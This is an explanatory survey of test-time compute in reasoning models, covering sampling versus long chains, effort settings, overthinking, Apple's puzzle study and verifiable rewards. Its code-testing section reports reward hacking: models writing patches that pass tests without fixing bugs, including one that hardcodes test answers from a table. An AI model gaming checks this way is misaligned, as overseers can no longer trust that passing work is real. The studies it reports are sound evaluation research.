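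Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that serial computation is more effective than parallel computation, because even a vote of 64 samples from the original Qwen model did not match s1-32B. But s1-32B had been further trained on the 1,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of long chains. In another of their experiments, which used s1-32B for both methods, a tree search called REBASE, with 16 parallel branches and a final vote, improved more with extra computation than a single long chain did. When the researchers asked for up to 512 steps in one chain, the response exceeded the context window on 12 of the 30 problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

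Developers can combine these methods. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the follow-up s1.1 models were trained on R1's chains of thought and used budget forcing with majority voting and REBASE.

When researchers repeatedly sampled from s1-32B until a chain was shorter than a set limit, tighter limits gave better accuracy. They suggest that short chains tend to be the ones that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. So when a model chooses its own chain length, a correlation between long chains and wrong answers doesn't show that forcing it to stop sooner would help.

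### Dividing computation by difficulty

If the best method depends on the question, a system can save computation by choosing the method for each question. Snell and colleagues tested this idea with tree search and revisions. For revisions, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it would learn to improve on earlier attempts. The model then generated one answer after another, with its four most recent answers as context.

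This is serial computation, but the model produces a series of complete answers instead of steps. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. Its training examples had never included a correct answer to revise. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the sequence. With this selection, a sequence of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent samples.

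With a budget of 128 answers, a single sequence of revisions worked best on easy questions, while splitting the answers among several independent sequences worked best on harder ones. This fits the idea that revising fixes details in an attempt that is already nearly right, whereas a fresh sample may take a different approach.

The researchers sorted questions into five levels by how difficult they were for this model, then used the best mixture for each level. With 64 answers per question, this did better than best-of-N with 256. Similarly, choosing the best search method for each level made 16 answers nearly as good as 64.

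The fourfold saving doesn't count the computation used to estimate how hard each question was. The researchers drew 2,048 samples per question for this, far more than the budget they were trying to divide. They acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. An effort setting is a cruder solution, in which the user or the model sets roughly how much thinking a question gets.

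Later comparisons have found that no method is best in every case. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens. The best method varied with the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. For a given type of model, the best achievable result improved as the budget rose.

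### A small model with more computation or a larger model

Money spent on inference could go towards training a larger model instead. To compare the two, Snell and colleagues used standard approximations. Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D_{\text{train}}$ tokens takes about $6PD_{\text{train}}$ operations, and generating $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens over the model's working life takes about $2PD_{\text{use}}$. A model with $M$ times as many parameters multiplies both costs by $M$. For the same total, the developer could keep the small model and multiply its inference-time compute by

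$$M + 3(M-1)\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}.$$

The larger model in the comparison was about 14 times the size of the small one. If the small model would normally generate 0.16 tokens for each token of training data, it could use about 258 times its normal computation per question and still match the larger model's total computation, including training. The multiplier falls to about 63 at 0.79 tokens and about 16 at 22 tokens. Heavy use favours the larger model because its training computation is spread over more questions.

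The small model with extra computation generally did better on easy and medium questions or with light use, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest questions or with heavy use. However, the larger model gave only a single greedy answer to each question, and a developer who had paid for it could also use extra computation to improve its answers.

Some later results are even more favourable to small models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems when the method was chosen to suit the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved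 26.7% for $51. The 29.6% figure depends on using the unit tests to identify a successful attempt.

Counting only arithmetic operations can also make small models look better than they are. To write each new token, the hardware must fetch the stored results for earlier tokens from memory, and long chains and multiple samples greatly increase this memory traffic. *Kinetics* counts this traffic in its analysis of models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. It concludes that earlier work significantly overestimated small models, and that extra inference-time compute is more effective in models above about 14 billion parameters than in smaller ones.

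However, running many samples of the same prompt can take less hardware time than running the same number of unrelated requests. The model can process the prompt once for all the samples, and the hardware can generate them in large batches because nobody is waiting for each one separately.

### The same trade in game-playing programs

Game programs used search to choose moves long before language models used it to answer questions. Chess programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, examined huge numbers of possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, used tree search both in play and in training. It trained by playing against itself with search, and its network learned from those games to suggest better moves before any search.

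*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used this method to measure how training and search substitute for each other. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 by 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

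The rate surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones suggests that search only has to improve the choice in one position, whereas training has to improve choices across every position the program may meet. Training is therefore a better choice than search for someone who needs millions of strong moves rather than one.

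Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time. A simple model gives the same result. If one player draws two random numbers and the other draws one, the first player has the highest number with probability 2/3. This model is equivalent to best-of-N with a perfect verifier. Jones says its match with the observed win rate may be a coincidence.

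Search is harder in poker because players can't see each other's cards. The value of a move depends on what each player believes about the other's hand, so a program can't just look ahead from a known position. Noam Brown (not the Brown who was lead author of *Large Language Monkeys*) worked on this problem before joining OpenAI, where he worked on o1. His 2020 paper with three colleagues, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended the AlphaZero approach to poker by searching over the players' possible beliefs as well as their cards.

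Games are unusually well suited to search because their rules determine exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can test as many continuations as computation allows. A language model working on an ordinary question has no such rules, so either a verifier has to judge the continuations or the model has to learn to judge them in training.

### Beyond the computation used in training

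A reasoning model learns how to use a long chain of thought from the chains it writes in training, so it may not use a much longer one well. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) therefore distinguishes models that improve with extra computation only up to the amounts they used in training from models that keep improving beyond them. He calls the second ability compute extrapolation.

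Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training. With compute extrapolation, its results would keep improving if it were allowed up to a million tokens; otherwise, the extra tokens would not help. This distinction applies to methods that a model learns, such as writing longer chains and working in a team of agents. It does not apply to majority voting, which is done by a separate program and not learned by the model.

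The longest task in training would be a poor reference point, because a single huge task could raise the maximum enormously while teaching the model very little. Tillman instead uses a level of computation per task, $N$, such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks using no more than $N$. He then proposes two measures:

- The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops improving. If a model improves until it has used 20 times $N$, its ceiling is 20.
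- The slope compares further gains with the earlier trend. If $f$ is the curve fitted to results below $N$, the slope at a larger amount $C$ is the number $p$ for which $f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$ equals the actual performance.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% at $N$ and the earlier curve predicts 70% at ten times $N$. If the model actually scores 65%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean the earlier trend continued, and a slope of 0 would mean the extra computation did not improve the score.

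Tillman sees "pretty good evidence" that o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from more computation per question at around the amounts they had used in training. He thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects extrapolation to be easiest in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect partial progress. He also expects ceilings and slopes to improve as models get better at managing long contexts and working in groups.

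Other evidence fits this account without confirming it. The gains from forcing s1-32B to keep thinking ended quickly, as expected of an early model with little ability to extrapolate. But that model had learned by imitation, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would give better results. More recently, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, saw some reason to think that new models improve results most when spending is high. These models may reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

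A new model could show that pattern because it extrapolates well, or because its developer trained it on longer tasks. To tell which, you would need to know $N$, but AI companies don't usually publish how much computation each training task used. Jones could make this kind of comparison in Hex because he ran the training himself. His programs searched 64 positions per move in training, and he tested them with up to 512.

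Tillman points out that compute extrapolation makes safety testing harder, because a test with a modest budget could miss a dangerous ability that appears with a larger budget. METR similarly notes that if results keep improving even at high spending, a score at one fixed budget is not enough to describe a model.

It is easy to underestimate how much computation those improvements require. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against thinking time has a logarithmic axis, so each equal step along it multiplies the computation by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread results presented this way. If every tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times the computation. The model needs that extra computation again for every new question, whereas the computation used in training is spread over all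 of them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

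If all the agents ran for the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent about 100 years. Running them in parallel reduced the wait to less than four days. But no single line of reasoning could be longer than 88 hours of work, so the problem must have allowed the agents to make progress in parallel. On a problem like repeated squaring, where each result depends on the one before, all but one of the 10,000 agents would have had almost nothing to do.

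Mathematics also suits this approach because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The checker is about as close as possible to the perfect verifier in the earlier calculation, provided that the formal statement matches the problem. Thousands of agents can fail without making the final proof less reliable. With the reward models that Brown and colleagues tested in place of the checker, adding agents would soon have stopped helping.

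It is less clear how much of the idea came from the run itself. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster said he was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on those sessions, according to an account relayed in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (anaguma, 2024). OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that his prompts could not have influenced its model. If the agents did start with a promising method, the 88 hours cover only the time taken to complete the proof, and finding the method from scratch might have taken far longer.

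Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why inference costs may rise. Models may cost more relative to a person doing the same task, or they may be taking on larger tasks that would also cost a person more. A large bill alone therefore doesn't show that a model needs more computation than before for the same work. The Navier–Stokes run was expensive at least partly because the task was large, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. It is also a plausible case of compute extrapolation, because it would be surprising if OpenAI had used even 1% of its training computation on tasks of that size.

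## How long to think, and when longer thinking stops helping

A model that writes 10,000 tokens before naming the capital of France wastes time and money, but 100 tokens are probably too few for a hard proof. Developers therefore want models to think longer on harder questions, and they have several ways to arrange this.

### Limits, targets and labels

The crudest way to control how long a model thinks is a hard limit on tokens. OpenAI lets customers set one that covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the tokens but gets no answer, so OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. Budget forcing avoids the empty response, but the model then has to answer from unfinished reasoning.

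A length penalty trains the model to be brief by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. Suppose a model gets 60% of its training questions right with chains of 500 tokens and 90% with chains of 5,000. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, short chains average 0.595 and long ones 0.85, so training favours long chains. If the penalty is ten times as large, the averages are 0.55 and 0.40, and training favours short chains. The size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the developer gives up to save tokens, and if it is too large, the model learns to guess.

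Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published a recipe that lets the user ask for a particular length. They started with an open model of 1.5 billion parameters that could already reason, and trained it on mathematics problems like this:

1. Choose a target at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and add an instruction to the question to think for that many tokens.
2. Let the model write several responses.
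3. Check each final answer and count the tokens in each response.
4. Calculate the reward for each response, and adjust the model towards the responses that earned most.

The reward is

$$r = c - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of tokens used, and $\alpha$ sets how much a missed target matters. Take $\alpha = 0.0003$ and a target of 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 1, and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0 if it hits the target and less if it misses. The target changes from question to question, so the model can't do well by settling on one length.

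In a second version, the target is an upper limit. A correct answer earns more reward the further it stays below the limit, and a wrong answer earns none. This suits easy questions better, because the first version also penalizes the model for finishing early.

An effort setting uses a word such as "low" or "high" instead of a number of tokens. A developer can fine-tune a model on short chains labelled "low" and long chains labelled "high", or use reinforcement learning with a larger length penalty when the prompt says "low". OpenAI notes that at every setting its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so the label doesn't fix a budget.

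Users can also switch thinking off in some models. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 have a flag for this, according to *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has levels of thinking instead. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 on a mix of examples with a chain of thought and examples with an empty thinking section. A flag in the prompt showed which kind of response should follow, so the same parameters could work as an ordinary model or a reasoning model.

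Another approach is to use a router, a separate program that reads the question and sends it to a cheap model or an expensive one. OpenAI used a router in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router has to estimate the difficulty from the question, whereas a reasoning model may detect halfway through that a problem is harder than it looked. But routing can save more money, because a small model is cheaper for every token it reads and writes.

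### What extra effort buys

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The current version, introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category covering factual knowledge and reasoning. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). The last two columns are calculated from the list price of $50 per million output tokens.

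| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, all tests | Minutes per task | Price of the output tokens | Points gained per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | $515 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | $910 | 2.3 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | $1,280 | 0.8 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | $1,615 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | $2,715 | 0.2 |

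The step from low to medium added about 12 times as many points per dollar of output tokens as the step from xhigh to max. The scores are rounded, so the gain shown as zero for xhigh could be almost one point.

The table leaves out the price of input, which matters because at max effort the model read 1.68 billion tokens, about 31 times as many as it wrote. With all costs included, Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $1.42 for low effort and $6.24 for max. Max effort scored 14 points higher for the extra $4.82, an average of 2.9 points per dollar.

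The blog post *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* estimates the cost per task of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at every setting from Artificial Analysis data. The post's scores come from an earlier version of the Index, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. From low to max, the scores were 51, 56, 57, 59 and 61, and the costs per task were $0.18, $0.29, $0.43, $0.63 and $0.95. The four steps up added about 45, 7, 10 and 6 points per extra dollar. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 63 at both xhigh and max, although max added roughly 87 hours of working time across the tests.

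Switching models can be a better deal than changing the effort setting. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the new GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Sol cost roughly $0.94 per task, less than GPT-6 Astra at low effort, which scored 43. OpenAI advises customers to use the xhigh effort setting only if their own tests show a clear benefit.

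### Working on after the answer is found

Early reasoning models were known for spending too much effort on trivial questions, which researchers call overthinking. *Do Not Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Xingyu Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3, although the first was already right.

The extra solutions waste tokens but do no other harm as long as the final answer stays the same. Overthinking can do more harm in agents, because they may never finish the task. In the blog post on GPT-5.6 Sol, one user reports that the model inspected a problem, revised its plan, inspected the problem again and then wrote another plan instead of making the requested change. This is a single user's experience, but such a failure is easy to miss in a benchmark score.

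### Does a longer chain cause mistakes?

Long chains of thought often have a higher error rate than short ones, but this doesn't show that the model would do better if it thought less, because hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. Its long chains are wrong ten times as often as its short ones, yet stopping early on the hard questions could have made it wrong on nearly all of them.

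A better comparison looks at several chains for the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured how far each chain's length was from the average for the correct chains. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, and on the hardest it stayed low. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct chains, and fell for much shorter or longer ones.

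This controls for differences between questions, but mistakes could still be making the model think longer, as Muennighoff and colleagues suggested for s1-32B. To find out whether longer thinking causes errors, researchers have to vary how long the model thinks about the same question.

The study of mechanics tasks varied the thinking setting on open models that had to set up simulations of mechanical systems. Token use rose from several dozen to a few thousand with more thinking. This raised the overall success of two Gemma 4 models and gpt-oss by 5% to 9% and reduced some kinds of physics error by factors of three to five, but it lowered the success of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on the same tasks.

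Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy, a pattern called inverse scaling. One of their questions was how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. With more thinking, some models tried to use the probability instead of answering "two". Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Longer thinking could lead models to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on weaker ones.

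The researchers varied the amount of thinking on the same questions, so this is good evidence that extra thinking can cause errors. The results don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose the tasks to bring them out. In OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), a researcher at the data company Hex reports getting the best results at low effort because the model "didn't chase bad leads". This example comes from ordinary use, but it is weak evidence because it is a customer's testimonial in promotional material.

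### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that thinking stops helping came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of $N$ disks needs at least $2^N - 1$ moves.
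- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. With $N$ of each colour, this takes at least $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary model V3. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed up to about 64,000 tokens.

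Whether thinking helped depended on the size of the puzzle. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero, although the reasoning models got somewhat further before they failed.

The chains of thought also changed with puzzle size. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles it tended to find the correct solution late, after several failures, and on the hardest it never found one.

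The argument that this reveals a limit on reasoning has four premises:

1. Enlarging a puzzle leaves its rules and method unchanged, so a model that has really learned the method should still be able to use it.
2. Beyond a certain size, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.
3. The models still had plenty of tokens left. Around the size where they began to fail, they started to think less, not more.
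4. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt barely helped, so the difficulty wasn't in discovering one.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models' problem-solving abilities don't generalize beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches may face fundamental barriers.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics challenged the second premise first, because some of the failures were unavoidable. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the solution is about 330,000 tokens long. That is five times what the models could write, so a model could get zero even if it understood the puzzle perfectly.

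*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to the acknowledgments, argues that the models have some awareness of these limits, so a model that stops listing moves may have recognized that the list won't fit. The *Comment* also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they supplied one. It concludes that the original tests failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing".

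Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps. Both sides have a point, because knowing a method and applying it hundreds of times without error are different abilities, and the puzzles mostly test the second.

Another criticism was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models were marked wrong for not solving them. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs can't all get across under the rules.

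In a revised version, the Apple researchers removed towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. This fixes most of the problem, though 12 disks may still be too many. The 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and the researchers prompted models to write out the complete list both while thinking and in the answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens.

### The failures that remain

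Neither criticism explains the failures on small puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but the models mostly failed it. Accuracy also collapsed on the checkers puzzle with four checkers of each colour, which needs only 24 moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the models began to have trouble at seven or eight disks. A solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or a few thousand tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

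Output limits also don't easily explain the fall in thinking when a model has used only a small part of its allowance. The fall was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. One possibility, which the experiment can't test, is that reinforcement learning taught the models to give up, since a long chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer earns no more reward than a short one.

The models probably knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm already, since it is in many programming textbooks, so it is not very surprising that giving it to them didn't help. If their problem was keeping track of the disks, a reminder of the method would do little. The researchers got a similar result with Checker Jumping, whose algorithm is less familiar, which supports their view that the models were bad at carrying out steps.

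Puzzle size alone doesn't explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, the results show that these models depended on familiarity and executed long procedures unreliably. Those are real weaknesses, but they don't establish a fundamental barrier or show that the thinking was an illusion, since it clearly helped on medium-sized puzzles.

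### How success falls as problems grow

A collapse that looks sudden on a chart may be a gradual decline. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline on four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model got 100 random problems at each size, up to 500 items.

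They fitted the chance of success on a problem of size $n$ with the formula

$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate on the smallest imaginable problem, and $p_\infty$ is the rate on enormous ones, which can be near 50% on a yes-or-no task because of guessing. A larger $\nu$ means success declines more slowly as problems grow. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and about 364 in the largest (70 billion).

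If every item carried the same small risk of a mistake, the decline would be exponential. For addition, those values correspond to a risk of about 3.7% per number in the smallest model and 0.27% in the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6, so larger models handled longer lists, but with diminishing returns.

The same curve can be applied to Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If success declined with the number of moves at the same rate as in the largest model's addition, and guessing never worked, it would be about 70% with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine, 6% with ten and 0.4% with eleven. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although nothing about the model changes between seven disks and eleven.

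The Apple researchers tried to rule out one version of this explanation by running R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness in choosing tokens. R1 then failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. But a model can still make mistakes when it always picks its most probable token, so the test doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors.

There is better evidence against a constant risk per move. If first mistakes come at around move 40 because each move has a 1-in-40 chance of error, a model should complete the 31 moves needed to solve five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. The risk per move therefore seems to rise with the size of the tower, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. Accumulated errors probably explain only part of the collapse.

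Laber and colleagues also measured the length of correct answers. Length grew as a power of problem size. When the task was finding an item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. Larger models didn't give consistently shorter answers. The researchers point out that an algorithm needs a certain number of steps regardless of what runs it, and that training may not reward using fewer tokens.

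All five models in the study were distilled from R1 and date from January 2025, and even the largest was far behind the best models of September 2026. Four were built on Qwen models and the largest on a Llama model, so size wasn't the only difference between them. The study counted a response as wrong if its reasoning was unfinished after 75,000 tokens.

### Newer models on long problems

More recent tests use different puzzles that can also be made larger. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about what is in front of or behind what, each written in two logically equivalent ways. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original wording by 20.6 percentage points. At medium and high effort, the model was almost perfect up to a problem size of 1,024.

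At size 2,048, GPT-5.4 at high effort still got 94% right with the original wording but only 65% with the equivalent one. No responses were cut short, so the output limit can't explain the gap. A model that had fully mastered the method should do equally well with either wording. Even so, the breakdown came at a far larger size than in the 2025 puzzles, and more thinking delayed it to even larger sizes.

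*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Accuracy declined as the proofs got deeper, and declined faster for provable statements. The models tended to answer that a statement couldn't be proved, which is correct for the unprovable half of the test even when the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

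The drop in thinking on harder problems that Apple reported appeared again, but only in some models, so it isn't true of reasoning models in general. Kimi K2.6 wrote the most at a depth of around 16 and less beyond it. Qwen3.6-27B peaked at depths of 8 to 10 and then levelled off at about 40,000 tokens, roughly half its allowance. Qwen3.5 kept writing more as the depth increased, though this didn't necessarily improve its proofs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote only slightly more as the depth increased and stayed below 20,000 tokens at every depth.

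GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games without instructions, depended heavily on the test conditions. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at max in this set-up. When the software instead preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories, the score was at least 98% at every setting from low to max.

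Higher effort was also cheaper. The whole test cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at max in the standard set-up, and $21,298 and $17,332 in the other set-up, probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. OpenAI saw a similar effect of memory with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. When the model could keep its reasoning, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens, so much of what looked like a limit on the models' reasoning came from making them start over.

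## Rewards that a program can check

The rewards a reasoning model receives for its rollouts in training shape how it uses its chain of thought. A verifiable reward comes from checking whether a response is correct, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model's estimate of how much people would like the response.

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which is better. The network learns to give the responses scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ so that the formula

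$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

fits the recorded choices. If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 88%. The scores only rank responses against each other, and a high score doesn't mean that a response is true.

The preferences sometimes come from a model instead of people. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and had another of its models choose the better response in each pair. Developers also mix both kinds of reward in one training run. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that the clean distinction between them is useful for teaching but rare in practice.

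### Matching the final answer

Comparing a final answer with a reference answer can be hard because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

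Most of the mistakes had little to do with mathematics. Some checkers accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. In one checker, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Rule-based checkers also struggle with units, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Models produce these variants less often in real training than they appeared in the test, so Xin's figures aren't error rates for training.

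One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed an error of 0.01%, which makes sense for rounded decimals. But 0.01% of 10,000 is 1, so when the right answer was 10,000, it accepted 10,001. It accepted every off-by-one answer above that size and none below it. AIME answers never exceed 999, so this problem doesn't affect them.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. It reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time, but they fail to accept 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, the checkers fail to accept 42% to 65% of right answers.

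### Running tests on code

Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with a test that the tenth is 55. A function that returns 55 for every input would pass. Real test suites are much larger but still cover only some possible inputs.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of GitHub problems selected to be solvable and fairly graded. A proposed fix must pass tests that the old code failed, as well as tests that check whether it broke anything else (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote wrong patches that passed the tests for 11 of 49 problems (22.4%). The stronger Sonnet 5.5 did so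 for an average of 57.8% of problems over three runs. One passing patch applied the required security settings only to the exact file names used in the tests.

Those models were instructed to cheat. To see what happens without such instructions, Rajan examined 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but a model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned the expected answers from a table.

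Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* explains that some tests check functions that the task never mentions, so a patch can fix the bug and still fail. (The article applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, which is a mistake.)

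### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check every step. The kernel is very reliable, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026).

One problem in the ProverBench collection is to find the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$. If $u$ stands for $y - 2x$, the correct formula is $u + x\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n$, but the problem swaps $x$ and $u$. The solution $x = 1$, $y = 4$ has $u = 2$, so the left side of the correct formula is $2 + \sqrt{3}$, which matches $n = 1$. The left side of the swapped formula is $1 + 2\sqrt{3}$, which isn't a power of $2 + \sqrt{3}$. A model that derives the correct formula gets no credit, because the formal statement it has to prove contains the wrong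 one. When researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements from several collections, one model solved three of them and another solved two.

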